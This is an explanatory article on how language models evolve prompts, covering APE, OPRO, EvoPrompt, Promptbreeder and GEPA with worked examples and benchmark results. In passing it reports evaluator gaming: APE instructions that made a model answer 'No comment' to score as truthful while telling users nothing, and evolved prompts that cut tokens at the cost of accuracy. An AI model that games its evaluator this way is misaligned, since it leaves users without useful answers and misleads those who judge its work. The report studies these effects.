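# How language models evolve their own prompts and instructions

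## What does it mean to evolve a prompt?

Prompt evolution is a method for improving the written instructions that steer a language model. A model writes variants of an instruction, a scoring procedure tests them, and the better variants become the starting point for the next round. The method comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers have long developed programs and designs through mutation and selection. It took its present form in 2022 and 2023, when language models had become good enough to write the variants themselves.

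### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a neural network that continues text. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes the training task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, as seemingly simple. Training sets the network's weights, which can number in the billions and normally stay fixed afterwards. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

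A language model's next-token probabilities depend on its weights and on the text so far, so changing the text changes the answer. A task prompt is text placed before a question to steer the model's answer. If "Show your working" comes before a long multiplication, the most likely next tokens are a first partial product rather than a final answer. Once the model has written the partial products, they become part of the text it predicts from, and the digits of the final answer are much easier to predict. The prompt changes the output without changing the weights, so Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, treat it as the model's program.

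A system prompt holds standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every session, whatever the user asks. An agent is a model together with software that lets it act over many steps. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). The agent's behaviour depends on both, so editing the prompts in Σ changes what the agent does while θ stays the same. Such an edit is usually quicker than retraining and easier to undo.

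Evolving only the prompt can have a large effect. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same fixed weights, and differed only in their system prompts. The agents had to work out expressions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and in the first round they got about 37% right. After 25 rounds of selection, agents from a market that fined wrong answers had prompts with lines like "Double-check your calculations" and got 94% right. Agents from a market that charged for every token of output had prompts with lines like "Do not write a single word" and got 10% right.

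### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions. It makes new candidates by varying the old ones, scores them, keeps some, and repeats. *EvoPrompt* (2023) uses a typical version. Its initial population is a set of prompts, some written by a language model. In each iteration, the model writes a new prompt from several existing prompts, following written instructions for mutation (altering a text) and crossover (combining texts). The algorithm scores the new prompts on a development set, a collection of questions with known answers, and keeps the best performers. It stops after a preset number of iterations.

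The evaluator is whatever scores the prompts, which may be a test set, a program or another model. A prompt's fitness is the score that decides whether it survives, whereas in biology fitness means the number of offspring an organism leaves. The prompt optimiser is the model and procedure that propose new prompts from the results of old ones. A lineage is a prompt together with the chain of prompts it descends from.

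Biologists also separate the genotype, the material that parents hand down, from the phenotype, the traits that an organism develops from it. For prompts, the genotype is the text, which is copied, and the phenotype is the model's behaviour under that text, which selection acts on. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2023) shows this separation clearly. Each of its thirty agents carried a one-sentence "gene", for example "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals". Suzuki and Arita gave the sentence to a language model and asked how such a character would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. The model chose a move for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds, and those 16 moves were the phenotype. Agents left offspring in proportion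 to their winnings, so a gene's wording affected reproduction only through the moves that the model derived from it.

Most prompt searches are less predictable than that, because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another, even with the same prompt.

### One round by hand

In this example, an optimiser evolves four task prompts for arithmetic, A, B, C and D, and an evaluator scores each on ten questions. The scores below are invented, but the selection rule is the binary tournament used in *Promptbreeder*. The optimiser draws two prompts, compares their scores, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. To mutate a prompt P, it joins P to a mutation prompt M, an instruction on how to rewrite a task prompt, and gives both to the model. Fernando and colleagues write this as P′ = LLM(M + P).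 Here M might be "Say this instruction again in another way, and improve it if you can." The draw pairs A with B and C with D.

| Slot | Prompt before | Correct out of 10 | Prompt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer the question. | 4 | Write each step on its own line and put the final number last. (from B) |
| B | Work through the problem one step at a time, then answer. | 7 | The same |
| C | You are a careful accountant. Check your result before you answer. | 6 | The same |
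| D | Answer with the number only. | 3 | You are a careful accountant. Do every sum twice and compare. (from C) |

The average score before the round was 5. If B and C score 7 and 6 again, the new A scores 8 and the new D scores 5, the average rises to 6.5. The whole rise comes from throwing out two weak prompts, because the average would also have been 6.5 if both children had equalled their parents, giving scores of 7, 7, 6 and 6. The rewriting produced one prompt better than any at the start and one worse than its parent.

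Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, guard against this mistake by counting a run as progress only if the final average beats the best single member of the starting population. Our average of 6.5 is below B's 7, so this round does not count as progress.

Chance also affects which prompts survive. If the draw had paired B with C and A with D, the second-best prompt would have disappeared, and "Answer the question" would have left a descendant. The scores are also noisy. If one prompt gets 70% of all such questions right and another 60%, and their results are independent, the worse prompt will still score higher on a ten-question test about 24% of the time. With 100 questions per prompt, the batch size in *Promptbreeder*, the figure drops to about 6%. Biologists use the word "drift" for population change caused by chance rather than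 by differences in fitness, and there is a lot of it when populations are small and tests are short.

### Why the model makes a different kind of mutation

Older evolutionary algorithms mutate at random. Suppose we did this to prompt D, one character at a time. Without the capital and the full stop, "answer with the number only" has 27 characters. Each can be replaced by any of 26 others, counting the space, so there are 27 × 26 = 702 possible changes, and nearly all of them produce misspellings. Some of the roughly 4 × 10³⁸ strings of this length are better instructions, but reaching one by single-character changes means passing through gibberish that earns no reward. Researchers can reduce the problem with predefined edits, though somebody still has to decide in advance which edits to allow. *ReflectivePrompt* (2025) lists several older searches of this type, including hill climbing and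 simulated annealing.

A language model avoids this problem because its training has made sensible sentences likely and gibberish unlikely. It can replace a whole clause while keeping the grammar intact, and it can draw on what people have written about doing arithmetic carefully. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), the operator is little more than a list of a few parent texts, which the model continues with a similar one.

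The clearest early measurement concerned programs. Lehman and colleagues wanted a mutation operator that worked "more like a human than a stochastic event", so they used a model trained on the changes that programmers make to code. They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, planted up to five bugs in it (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor), and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it never succeeded in 100,000 trials. The model, with only 300 million parameters, could still fix all five at once. The gap is probably smaller for prompts, since one wrong character seldom ruins a prompt, but the advantage is of the same kind because a model can make several changes in one step that only make sense together.

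The regularities that keep a model's rewrites sensible also pull them towards the same few forms. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models mutate small programs in chains of 300 successive mutations, accepting every valid result with no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations produced a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation of the same programs showed no comparable convergence.

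A transmission bias is a systematic change that copying itself introduces. To look for one in their prompts, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third set of populations in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in these populations rose from 38% to 67%. Ten runs were too few to rule out chance, but the increase suggests that a model asked only for "variation" tends to write more elaborate prompts, which happen to work better for arithmetic.

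### Inheriting what the parent learned

In the round above, the model received only the winning prompt, with no information about which three questions B got wrong. This resembles inheritance as modern biology mostly understands it, in which a blacksmith's children do not inherit the strong right arm developed at the forge. The French zoologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that organisms could pass on such acquired traits. In Lamarckian inheritance for prompts, the offspring receive what was learned or produced while the parent was in use.

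This is easy to arrange. Suppose B lost two of its three points by dropping a carried digit. If we show the model those answers along with the prompt, it may write, "Work through the problem one step at a time, and write down every digit you carry." The child prompt now has an instruction about carried digits that was not in its parent's text and that came from the mistakes made with the parent.

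*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much inherited learning could help a population adapt to a changed environment. Under the paper's Darwinian mechanism, behaviours never change within a lineage, so selection can only spread a good behaviour that already exists, which can take arbitrarily long if few members have it. Under its Lamarckian mechanism, each generation also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap by learning and passes on the gain. The population needs 223 generations on average to cut its shortfall in growth to a hundredth of the initial level if that fraction is 1%, and 22 if it is 10%. The fraction for a model that rewrites prompts would have to be measured by experiment, and it could be negative when the model draws the wrong lesson from a mistake.

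### Degrees of self-reference

Self-reference here means a loop in which the text being improved also shapes how later improvements are made. Ren and colleagues trace concrete algorithms for this back to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that evolution could act on learning procedures as well as on solutions. Prompt optimisers vary in how self-referential they are, depending on how much of the loop people still write by hand.

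At the low end, as in *EvoPrompt*, the model only proposes prompts. M, the selection rule and the evaluator stay as their author wrote them. A better task prompt makes a better parent, but it doesn't improve how the model rewrites prompts.

An optimiser can also give the model a record of its own failures, as in the carried-digit example. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) describes GEPA, a system in which the model reflects in plain language on transcripts of trial and error before it proposes a change. A prompt then influences later prompts through the mistakes it causes as well as through its wording.

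*Promptbreeder* also evolves its mutation prompts. The language model takes a mutation prompt M and a hyper-mutation prompt H, which is an instruction for rewriting M, and generates a new mutation prompt, M′ = LLM(H + M).

Other systems apply the whole optimiser to itself. In STOP, again in Weng's account, a program that improves other programs also tries to improve its own code. In *SePO* (2026), the agent that writes system prompts for other agents uses the same procedure to rewrite its own system prompt.

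Even then, some part of the system stays outside the loop, usually the evaluator. Weng argues that the evaluator should stay there, because the loop will optimise whatever signal it receives. Lo and Zhao prove for their model that when the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants only brings the agent to that target sooner.

### Two questions about the populations

So far, "evolution" has meant a search procedure, as engineers use the word. Whether populations of prompts evolve in the biologist's sense is a separate question. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes argue that populations of language-model agents meet the conditions for natural selection. One condition is heredity, which means that offspring tend to resemble their own parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. This is the condition in doubt when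 a model rewrites the prompts. When Chong and colleagues asked a model to rewrite one agent's prompt to take on a set share of another agent's behaviour, free rewriting produced only about a third of the requested share.

The other question is whether text that no optimiser manages could carry forward a change in behaviour that nobody chose or checked. Agents now save instructions, notes and rules in one session that they or other agents read in later ones, and this text can pass from agent to agent without being scored on a test set. The market experiment gives a reason to ask. The market that charged for tokens neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy, and neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had access to the payment rule. Wrong answers still spread through the population, because the prompts that saved tokens also stopped the model from working things out.

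## How does a model search for prompts under a fixed rule?

In the prompt optimisers of 2022 and 2023, the model writes the new prompts but people write the rule for making them, so these methods involve little self-reference. Researchers still compare new optimisers with three of them: Automatic Prompt Engineer, OPRO and EvoPrompt. The original scores were measured on models of that time, such as InstructGPT, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and are a poor guide to how much the methods would improve a current model's results.

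### Automatic Prompt Engineer

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) needs no prompt to start from. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, gave a model five examples of a task and asked it to infer the instruction behind them. If the examples pair "cat" with "cats" and "box" with "boxes", a sensible guess is "Write the plural of the word." The model guesses about 50 times, and its random choice of tokens makes the guesses differ. APE then looks for the instruction ρ with the highest expected score,

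ρ* = arg max E[ f(ρ, Q, A) ],

where Q is an input, A is the correct output, and f is 1 if the model answers A when it receives ρ and Q, and 0 if it doesn't. To save computing, APE first scores every guess on a few examples, drops the weak ones, and tests the survivors on more.

InstructGPT did at least as well with APE's instructions as with human-written ones on all 24 short language tasks tested. The average score over the middle half of the results was 0.81 with APE's instructions and 0.75 with the human-written ones.

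Up to this point, APE only generates and filters prompts, and no prompt descends from another. In an optional second stage, the model receives a high-scoring instruction and writes a variant with a similar meaning, and the variants go through the same filter. This raised the general quality of the pool, but Zhou and colleagues found that quality "seems to stabilize after three rounds", and the best instruction usually stayed the same. They switched the second stage off by default. The rule that variants must keep a similar meaning probably explains much of the limited improvement, since paraphrases differ too little in content for selection to make much difference.

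The same experiments included an early example of instructions that scored well with the evaluator without being useful. When APE selected instructions only for truthful answers, some of the chosen instructions led the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but gives the user no information.

### OPRO

In Optimization by PROmpting, or OPRO, the model sees how well earlier prompts did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, used one model as the scorer, which answers the questions, and another (sometimes the same one) as the optimiser, which writes the prompts. They call the optimiser's whole input the meta-prompt. It has three parts:

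- The 20 best prompts so far, each with its score, from worst to best. Early in one run the list included "Let's figure it out!" with 61 and "Let's solve the problem." with 63.
- Three questions from the training set with their answers, and a marker showing where the new prompt will go.
- A request for a new text that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

At each step, OPRO sends the meta-prompt to the optimiser eight times and collects up to eight new prompts. The scorer tries each one on a fixed sample of training questions. OPRO then adds the new prompts and their scores to the list and keeps only the best 20. The search stops when the optimiser can no longer find anything better or when it reaches a maximum number of steps, 200 by default. A full run can test up to 1,600 prompts. On GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, the sample held about 260 questions,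 so testing 1,600 prompts takes more than 400,000 answers from the scorer.

One run on GSM8K, with PaLM 2-L as the scorer, went like this:

| Step | New prompt | Accuracy on the training sample |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem. | 60.5% |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2% |
| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3% |
| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9% |
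| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2% |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |

On the separate test questions, the "deep breath" prompt also scored 80.2%. The best-known human-written prompt, "Let's think step by step", scored 71.8%, and the model scored 34.0% without a prompt. But "Let's do the math!" had already reached 76.3% on the test, so a hundred further steps added about four points.

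A very good prompt takes several steps to improve the whole search because it shares the list with much weaker prompts, which the optimiser also imitates. As imitations of the good prompt push the weak ones off the list, the average score of each new batch jumps. In tests with another scorer, Yang and colleagues got worse results when they hid the list's scores or put its best prompts first, perhaps because models tend to copy text near the end of their input.

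APE gained little from repetition, but it seems to have helped Yang and colleagues. As a control, they asked for 50 prompts in one step, giving the model only the starting prompt and its score. None beat the starting prompt, which got 60.8% on the test, while the full loop found "Let's do the math!" in about as many attempts. This is one comparison from a weak starting point, and APE was already near its ceiling on easier tasks. Still, both results would make sense if repetition helps mainly when the model can see which earlier attempts worked.

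The gains also depended on the scorer. With a different Google model, text-bison, as the scorer, OPRO's best prompt got 68.5% on GSM8K, only about three points above the best human-written or APE prompt. When GPT-4 wrote the prompts for text-bison, the best one scored 62.7%, lower than "Let's think step by step". Training scores were often 5 to 20 points above test scores, which suggests that the search had partly overfitted to the training examples.

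A prompt that works well on one model may work poorly on another. APE found a prompt beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way" that scored 43.0% on GSM8K with InstructGPT, compared with 40.7% for "Let's think step by step". On PaLM 2-L, the same prompt scored 13 points lower than "Let's think step by step".

### EvoPrompt, the genetic version

EvoPrompt is the closest of the three to a textbook evolutionary algorithm. It usually keeps ten prompts and runs for ten rounds. For example, a round of the genetic version could start with the four arithmetic prompts from the end of the round done by hand, with A scoring 8 out of 10, B 7, C 6 and D 5.

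EvoPrompt draws two parents with probabilities proportional to their scores:

pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + s_N).

The scores add up to 26, so each draw has an 8/26, or 31%, chance of picking A and a 19% chance of picking D. Suppose A ("Write each step on its own line and put the final number last") and C ("You are a careful accountant. Check your result before you answer") are picked. The model first crosses them, which might give "You are a careful accountant. Write each step on its own line and check your result before you answer." Then it mutates the result, perhaps to "You are a careful bookkeeper. Put each step on its own line and check the total before you answer." EvoPrompt makes four new prompts this way, scores them, and keeps the best four of the eight old and new prompts.

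Drawing parents by score favors better prompts only weakly. If a population's scores run from 70% to 80%, the best prompt is just 1.14 times as likely to become a parent as the worst. Most of the selection happens when the search culls low-scoring prompts. The ablations in *EvoPrompt* support this, since choosing parents entirely at random lowered the average score over two tasks only from 48.2 to 47.5.

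Crossover can also produce a prompt that performs worse than both of its parents. Yang and colleagues found that on PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but a natural blend, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored only 49.4%. The search can discard such a prompt, but it has to evaluate it first.

### EvoPrompt, the differential-evolution version

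Differential evolution was designed for lists of numbers. To improve a solution x, it takes three others, a, b and c, and computes

y = a + F(b − c),

where F is a scaling factor. Suppose b = (3, 5), c = (3, 1), a = (2, 2) and F = 0.5. The scaled difference is (0, 2), so y = (2, 4). Where b and c agree, the difference is zero and a keeps its own value. The algorithm then builds a trial solution by taking each number from either x or y, and replaces x if the trial is better.

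EvoPrompt has the model imitate this in words, using the best current prompt as a. In this example, x is prompt B ("Work through the problem one step at a time, then answer"), b and c are prompts C and D, and a is prompt A, the best of the four.

1. The model finds where C and D differ. Both begin "You are a careful accountant", but C goes on "Check your result before you answer" and D "Do every sum twice and compare."
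2. It mutates only the differing parts, perhaps to "Estimate the result first" and "Redo any sum that looks wrong."
3. It works some of this into A, giving "Write each step on its own line, redo any sum that looks wrong, and put the final number last."
4. It crosses that with B, giving "Work through the problem one step at a time, redo any sum that looks wrong, and put the final number last."

The child replaces B only if it scores above 7. The mention of the accountant has dropped out, like the two 3s in the numerical example. Each prompt serves as x in turn and is compared only with its own child, so a mediocre prompt can survive longer than in the genetic version.

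### What EvoPrompt gained

The main test in *EvoPrompt* used Alpaca-7b, a small open model, on seven classification tasks, with GPT-3.5 writing the variants. Averaging the seven scores gives 69.7% for human-written instructions, 73.7% for APE, 76.2% for the genetic version and 77.1% for differential evolution. (The paper prints a slightly higher average for the human-written instructions, 71.07%, which its own seven scores do not produce.)

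The search helped most where the human-written prompt hardly worked. Half of the gain over human-written prompts came from one task, classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The human-written prompt scored 49.75% on that task, about the same as random guessing, while differential evolution reached 75.55%. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the human-written prompt already scored 93.7%, and the gain was about one point.

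EvoPrompt also improved text summaries and simplifications by the standard automatic measures. On 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, *EvoPrompt* compared its prompts for GPT-3.5 with "Let's think step by step". The genetic version gained 2.5 points on average and differential evolution gained 3.5, with a largest gain of 25 on a single task. These results came from single runs, which chose among prompts by their scores on 50 questions per task. If a prompt's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is larger than either average gain. The search therefore probably discarded many prompts that were better than the ones it kept.

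### A scored history or a pair of parents

The methods differ most in what they give the model when it writes the next prompt. *SPELL* (Li and Wu, 2023) is an intermediate case that gives the model one or two parent prompts with their scores.

| Method | Earlier prompts the model sees | Scores shown? | Example questions shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE, second stage | One | No | No |
| EvoPrompt, genetic | Two parents | No | No |
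| EvoPrompt, differential evolution | Four: x, the two that differ, and the best | No | No |
| SPELL | One or two parents | Yes | No |
| OPRO | Up to 20 | Yes | Yes |

In EvoPrompt, scores determine which prompts become parents and which survive, but the model that writes the child prompt is given only the prompts' wording. OPRO includes the scores in the model's input, so if short, brisk prompts are scoring well, the model can write another. But parentage is harder to trace in OPRO. Each EvoPrompt child has identified parents, while an OPRO prompt may draw on any of 20 earlier prompts, which makes it harder to test whether new prompts resemble their parents.

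Example questions also make a practical difference. Yang and colleagues started OPRO and EvoPrompt from the same two generic prompts on GSM8K. OPRO improved steadily while EvoPrompt got worse, which they attributed to EvoPrompt's model never seeing the task. However, two prompts are a very small population for a method that recombines prompts. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) later found no such harm on GSM8K, where EvoPrompt reached 53.5% from generic starting prompts and 50.9% from task-specific ones.

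On news classification, EvoPrompt stayed at 23.2% when it started from generic prompts, compared with 88.7% from task-specific ones, because none of its prompts got the model to produce valid labels. Selection had no useful prompts to spread, and rewriting the parents never introduced the missing information, as can happen under Lo and Zhao's Darwinian mechanism. CAPO, an evolutionary method built on EvoPrompt, also gives the rewriting model a description of the task, and it reached 89.3% from the same kind of generic start.

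Once a prompt has a perfect training score, neither selection nor a list of scores can be used to distinguish it from a better one. In Li and Wu's test on film reviews, the best prompt classified all 32 training sentences correctly, but 89.2% of new ones.

### The rule never changes

APE asks for a variant with a similar meaning in every round. EvoPrompt repeats its two or four steps, and SPELL keeps suggesting "word replacements, active/positive voice conversions, adding words or delete words". OPRO comes closest to an exception, because its list of examples changes at every step, which changes what the optimiser is likely to write. But the request under the list, the way the list is sorted and the number of prompts on it stay the same from step 1 to step 200.

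The choice of rule can matter as much as the search. In one ablation, *EvoPrompt* replaced the first two steps of differential evolution with the instruction "Randomly mutate Prompt 1 and Prompt 2", and accuracy on the subjectivity task fell from 75.6% to 69.9%. A person had found the better rule. If that person had written the worse one, the search could not have corrected it, because it selects only among task prompts.

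Zehle and colleagues point out that rules that ask a model for a "better" prompt also assume the model can identify what makes a prompt good. Small changes of wording affect accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. Their own rewriting instructions therefore ask only for a merger or a variation, and they use test scores to judge the results.

### The same methods on newer models

Researchers still use all three methods as baselines, for instance in *Multimodal Prompt Optimization* (2025), which covers models that accept other inputs besides text. They often simplify the methods. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) uses an "APE-style" baseline that writes new prompts from the task description alone, with no record of earlier rounds, so a weak result for it is stronger evidence against plain guessing and filtering than against APE as Zhou and colleagues designed it.

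The most careful re-test of the other two is by Zehle and colleagues. They ran OPRO and the genetic version of EvoPrompt on three open models and five tasks, three times each, and stopped every run at 5 million input tokens. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Starting prompts | OPRO | EvoPrompt | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.9% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.1% | 70.5% | 75.1% | 79.2% |
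| Mistral-Small-24B | 62.2% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 77.3% |

Both older methods still gained 4 to 9 points, and neither was clearly better than the other. CAPO's lead comes partly from putting worked examples in the prompt, which the older methods don't do. Without the examples, its score on GSM8K with Llama fell from 73.7% to 59.2%, still above EvoPrompt's 50.9%. In CAPO's runs, 97% of the input tokens went to testing prompts and 3% to producing them.

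Whether the gains shrink on stronger models depends partly on the method. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) tested APE and OPRO on a Gemini model and on GPT-4o, which had the higher starting scores. OPRO added 20 points to the Gemini model's score on GSM8K and 17 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 8 and 5 for GPT-4o. APE's gains hardly differed between the models, but they were only 2 to 4 points. OPRO also needed about a hundred times as many model calls as APE. GPT-4o's starting score on GSM8K, 69.7%, is low for a model of its ability, so some of the improvement may have come from correcting the format of the answers rather than the arithmetic.

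Later optimisers can still help strong models on tasks they don't already do almost perfectly. *GFlowPO* (2026) tested prompts for GPT-4.1 on six BIG-Bench Hard tasks where the model fell short of near-perfect accuracy. Human-written prompts averaged 71.2%, and those from three optimisers reached between 72.3% and 77.5%. GEPA, in which the model also reads about its failures, was one of the better optimisers. The average gain over all tasks would presumably be smaller, because the experiment left out those that GPT-4.1 could already do.

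*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, testing six newer optimisers on eight models with chess puzzles. It did not include APE, OPRO or EvoPrompt. The most similar method it tested was COPRO, which rewrites instructions and picks among them by score alone. COPRO had the smallest effect of the six. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser, but weaker models did not reliably gain more. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%, while GPT-4o Mini started at 5.8% and did not improve.

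GPT-5.6 Luna started at 31.7%, and no optimiser raised its average. Muse Spark started at almost the same score and had no significant gain either. Even with the starting prompt, these two models wrote more than a thousand tokens per move, whereas Flash Lite wrote about 14. The famous prompts of 2023 probably raised scores mainly by getting a model to work through a problem before answering, and a model that already does so gains less from being told to. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered in about 12 tokens and also showed no significant gain.

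## What changes when the model reads its own failures?

In reflective mutation, the rewriting model reads a record of the parent prompt's attempts, including the reasoning, any tool calls, the answers and any written feedback from the evaluator. It works out why the parent failed before editing the prompt, which is how the arithmetic prompt gained its line about carried digits.

The value of reading failures depends on the feedback. Suppose an agent has to find three Wikipedia articles to check a claim, and it finds two. The score records only a failure. A feedback message can include the name of the missing article, and the transcript shows the query that missed it, so the model can write a rule such as "After the first search, look up the people named in the articles you found."

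### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is the reflective optimiser that most later work uses as its baseline. It can handle systems that call a model several times with different prompts, for example one prompt for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. A candidate is a full set of these prompts. The tasks fall into a training set, whose transcripts the model may read, and a validation set, which supplies only scores. GEPA starts with one candidate and repeats five steps:

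1. It draws a parent from the pool of candidates.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch of training tasks, three in the original experiments, and saves the transcripts and feedback.
3. A model reads these together with one of the parent's prompts and writes a new version of that prompt.
4. GEPA runs the child on the same small batch, and throws it away if it doesn't score higher than the parent.
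5. If the child does score higher, GEPA tests it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

Step 4 saves a lot of computing, since rejecting a bad child takes three attempts instead of the 300 or so in a full validation. But it is a weak filter. If parent and child each solve any given task 60% of the time, independently, the child will still beat the parent on three tasks about 34% of the time.

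In step 3, the model follows an instruction to collect niche facts about the task from the feedback and write them into the prompt, along with any strategy that worked. This is nearly pure Lamarckian inheritance, and it can turn a one-line prompt into a page of rules.

GEPA can also merge lineages. Suppose the query prompt has improved in one lineage and the summary prompt has improved in another from the same ancestor. If neither lineage scores below the ancestor, GEPA builds a child with both new prompts, copied word for word. But the two prompts may not work well together. Across six tasks, merging raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.2% to 66.4% but lowered that of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 54.9% to 52.4%.

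### Pareto selection

GEPA's rule for choosing parents looks at individual questions. Take three prompts and four validation questions:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 75% |
| B | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 50% |
| C | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 25% |

C has the lowest average score, but it is the only prompt that solves question 4, so its text may contain a useful idea that A lacks. A solves every question B solves and one more, so in economics terms A dominates B. The prompts that no other prompt dominates form the Pareto frontier. GEPA keeps A and C as possible parents and drops B. It then picks a parent with probability proportional to the number of questions on which each has the best score, which gives A a 75% chance and C 25%. Under EvoPrompt's rule, which uses total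 scores, B would be twice as likely as C to become a parent.

The GEPA paper tested Pareto selection on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, changing only how the search picked parent prompts. Pareto selection gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best candidate and 5.1 for choosing from the best four. In an example run, the search that always picked the best candidate found one improvement and spent the rest of its budget failing to refine it.

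The rule has a drawback when answers are noisy. C may have solved question 4 by luck, and in a validation set with hundreds of questions, a poor prompt has many chances to get one right by luck.

### GEPA against MIPROv2 and GRPO

The developers compared GEPA with two rivals. MIPROv2 is a prompt optimiser that has a model propose instructions, collects worked examples, and uses a statistical model of past scores to decide which combinations to try. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) changes the weights by reinforcement learning. It samples a group of answers to the same question, gives each a reward r, and computes

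Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If three answers out of twelve are right and earn a reward of 1, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all twelve are wrong, every A is zero and training learns nothing from that question. A model reading the twelve transcripts might still see where they went wrong.

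The revised results of February 2026 put GEPA ahead of GRPO by 6 points on average and by up to 20, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts (a rollout is one attempt at one task). These are the scores for Qwen3 8B, in percent:

| Task | Start | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
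| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (obeying exact constraints on the output) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Two of the six tasks, HotpotQA and HoVer, account for 93% of GEPA's average lead over GRPO. In both, the feedback names the articles that the system has yet to find. On the other four tasks the lead averages 0.7 points, and on AIME, GRPO's weight training clearly won.

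The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But GRPO ended that run below its starting score, and GEPA gained less than two points, so IFBench is a poor task for measuring how fast either method learns. Over whole runs, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task, still 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO.

GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 was larger, about 7 points for each of the two models. Later comparisons by other groups had mixed results. *SecureForge* (2026) found GEPA significantly better at reducing security flaws in generated code. In *PrefPO* (2026), which ran both methods ten times on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, MIPROv2 averaged 87.3% and GEPA 87.0%.

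### An independent replication

In the most informative replication, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran the official GEPA code on two newer open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, using Claude Opus 4.8 to read the failures. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, the task where GEPA did best in the original experiments. DeepSeek's score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points, and the search for Qwen returned the one-line starting prompt because it found nothing better.

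This contradicts the original result less directly than it seems to. In the original experiments, the system had to search for articles, and GEPA could improve the queries. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models ten paragraphs that already included the two they needed. Both models scored above 81% with the starting prompt, so there was much less for a better prompt to fix.

In the MATH-500 run, the reflecting model reached DeepSeek's winning prompt in only two rewrites of the starting prompt, "Solve the math problem. Give the final answer inside \boxed{}." The first rewrite told the model to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals. The second added how to write multiple-choice answers and reminders about particular areas of maths. GEPA rejected two other proposals after the small batch. A third had a slightly lower average than the winner but stayed on the frontier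 because it did better on some questions, as C did in the example.

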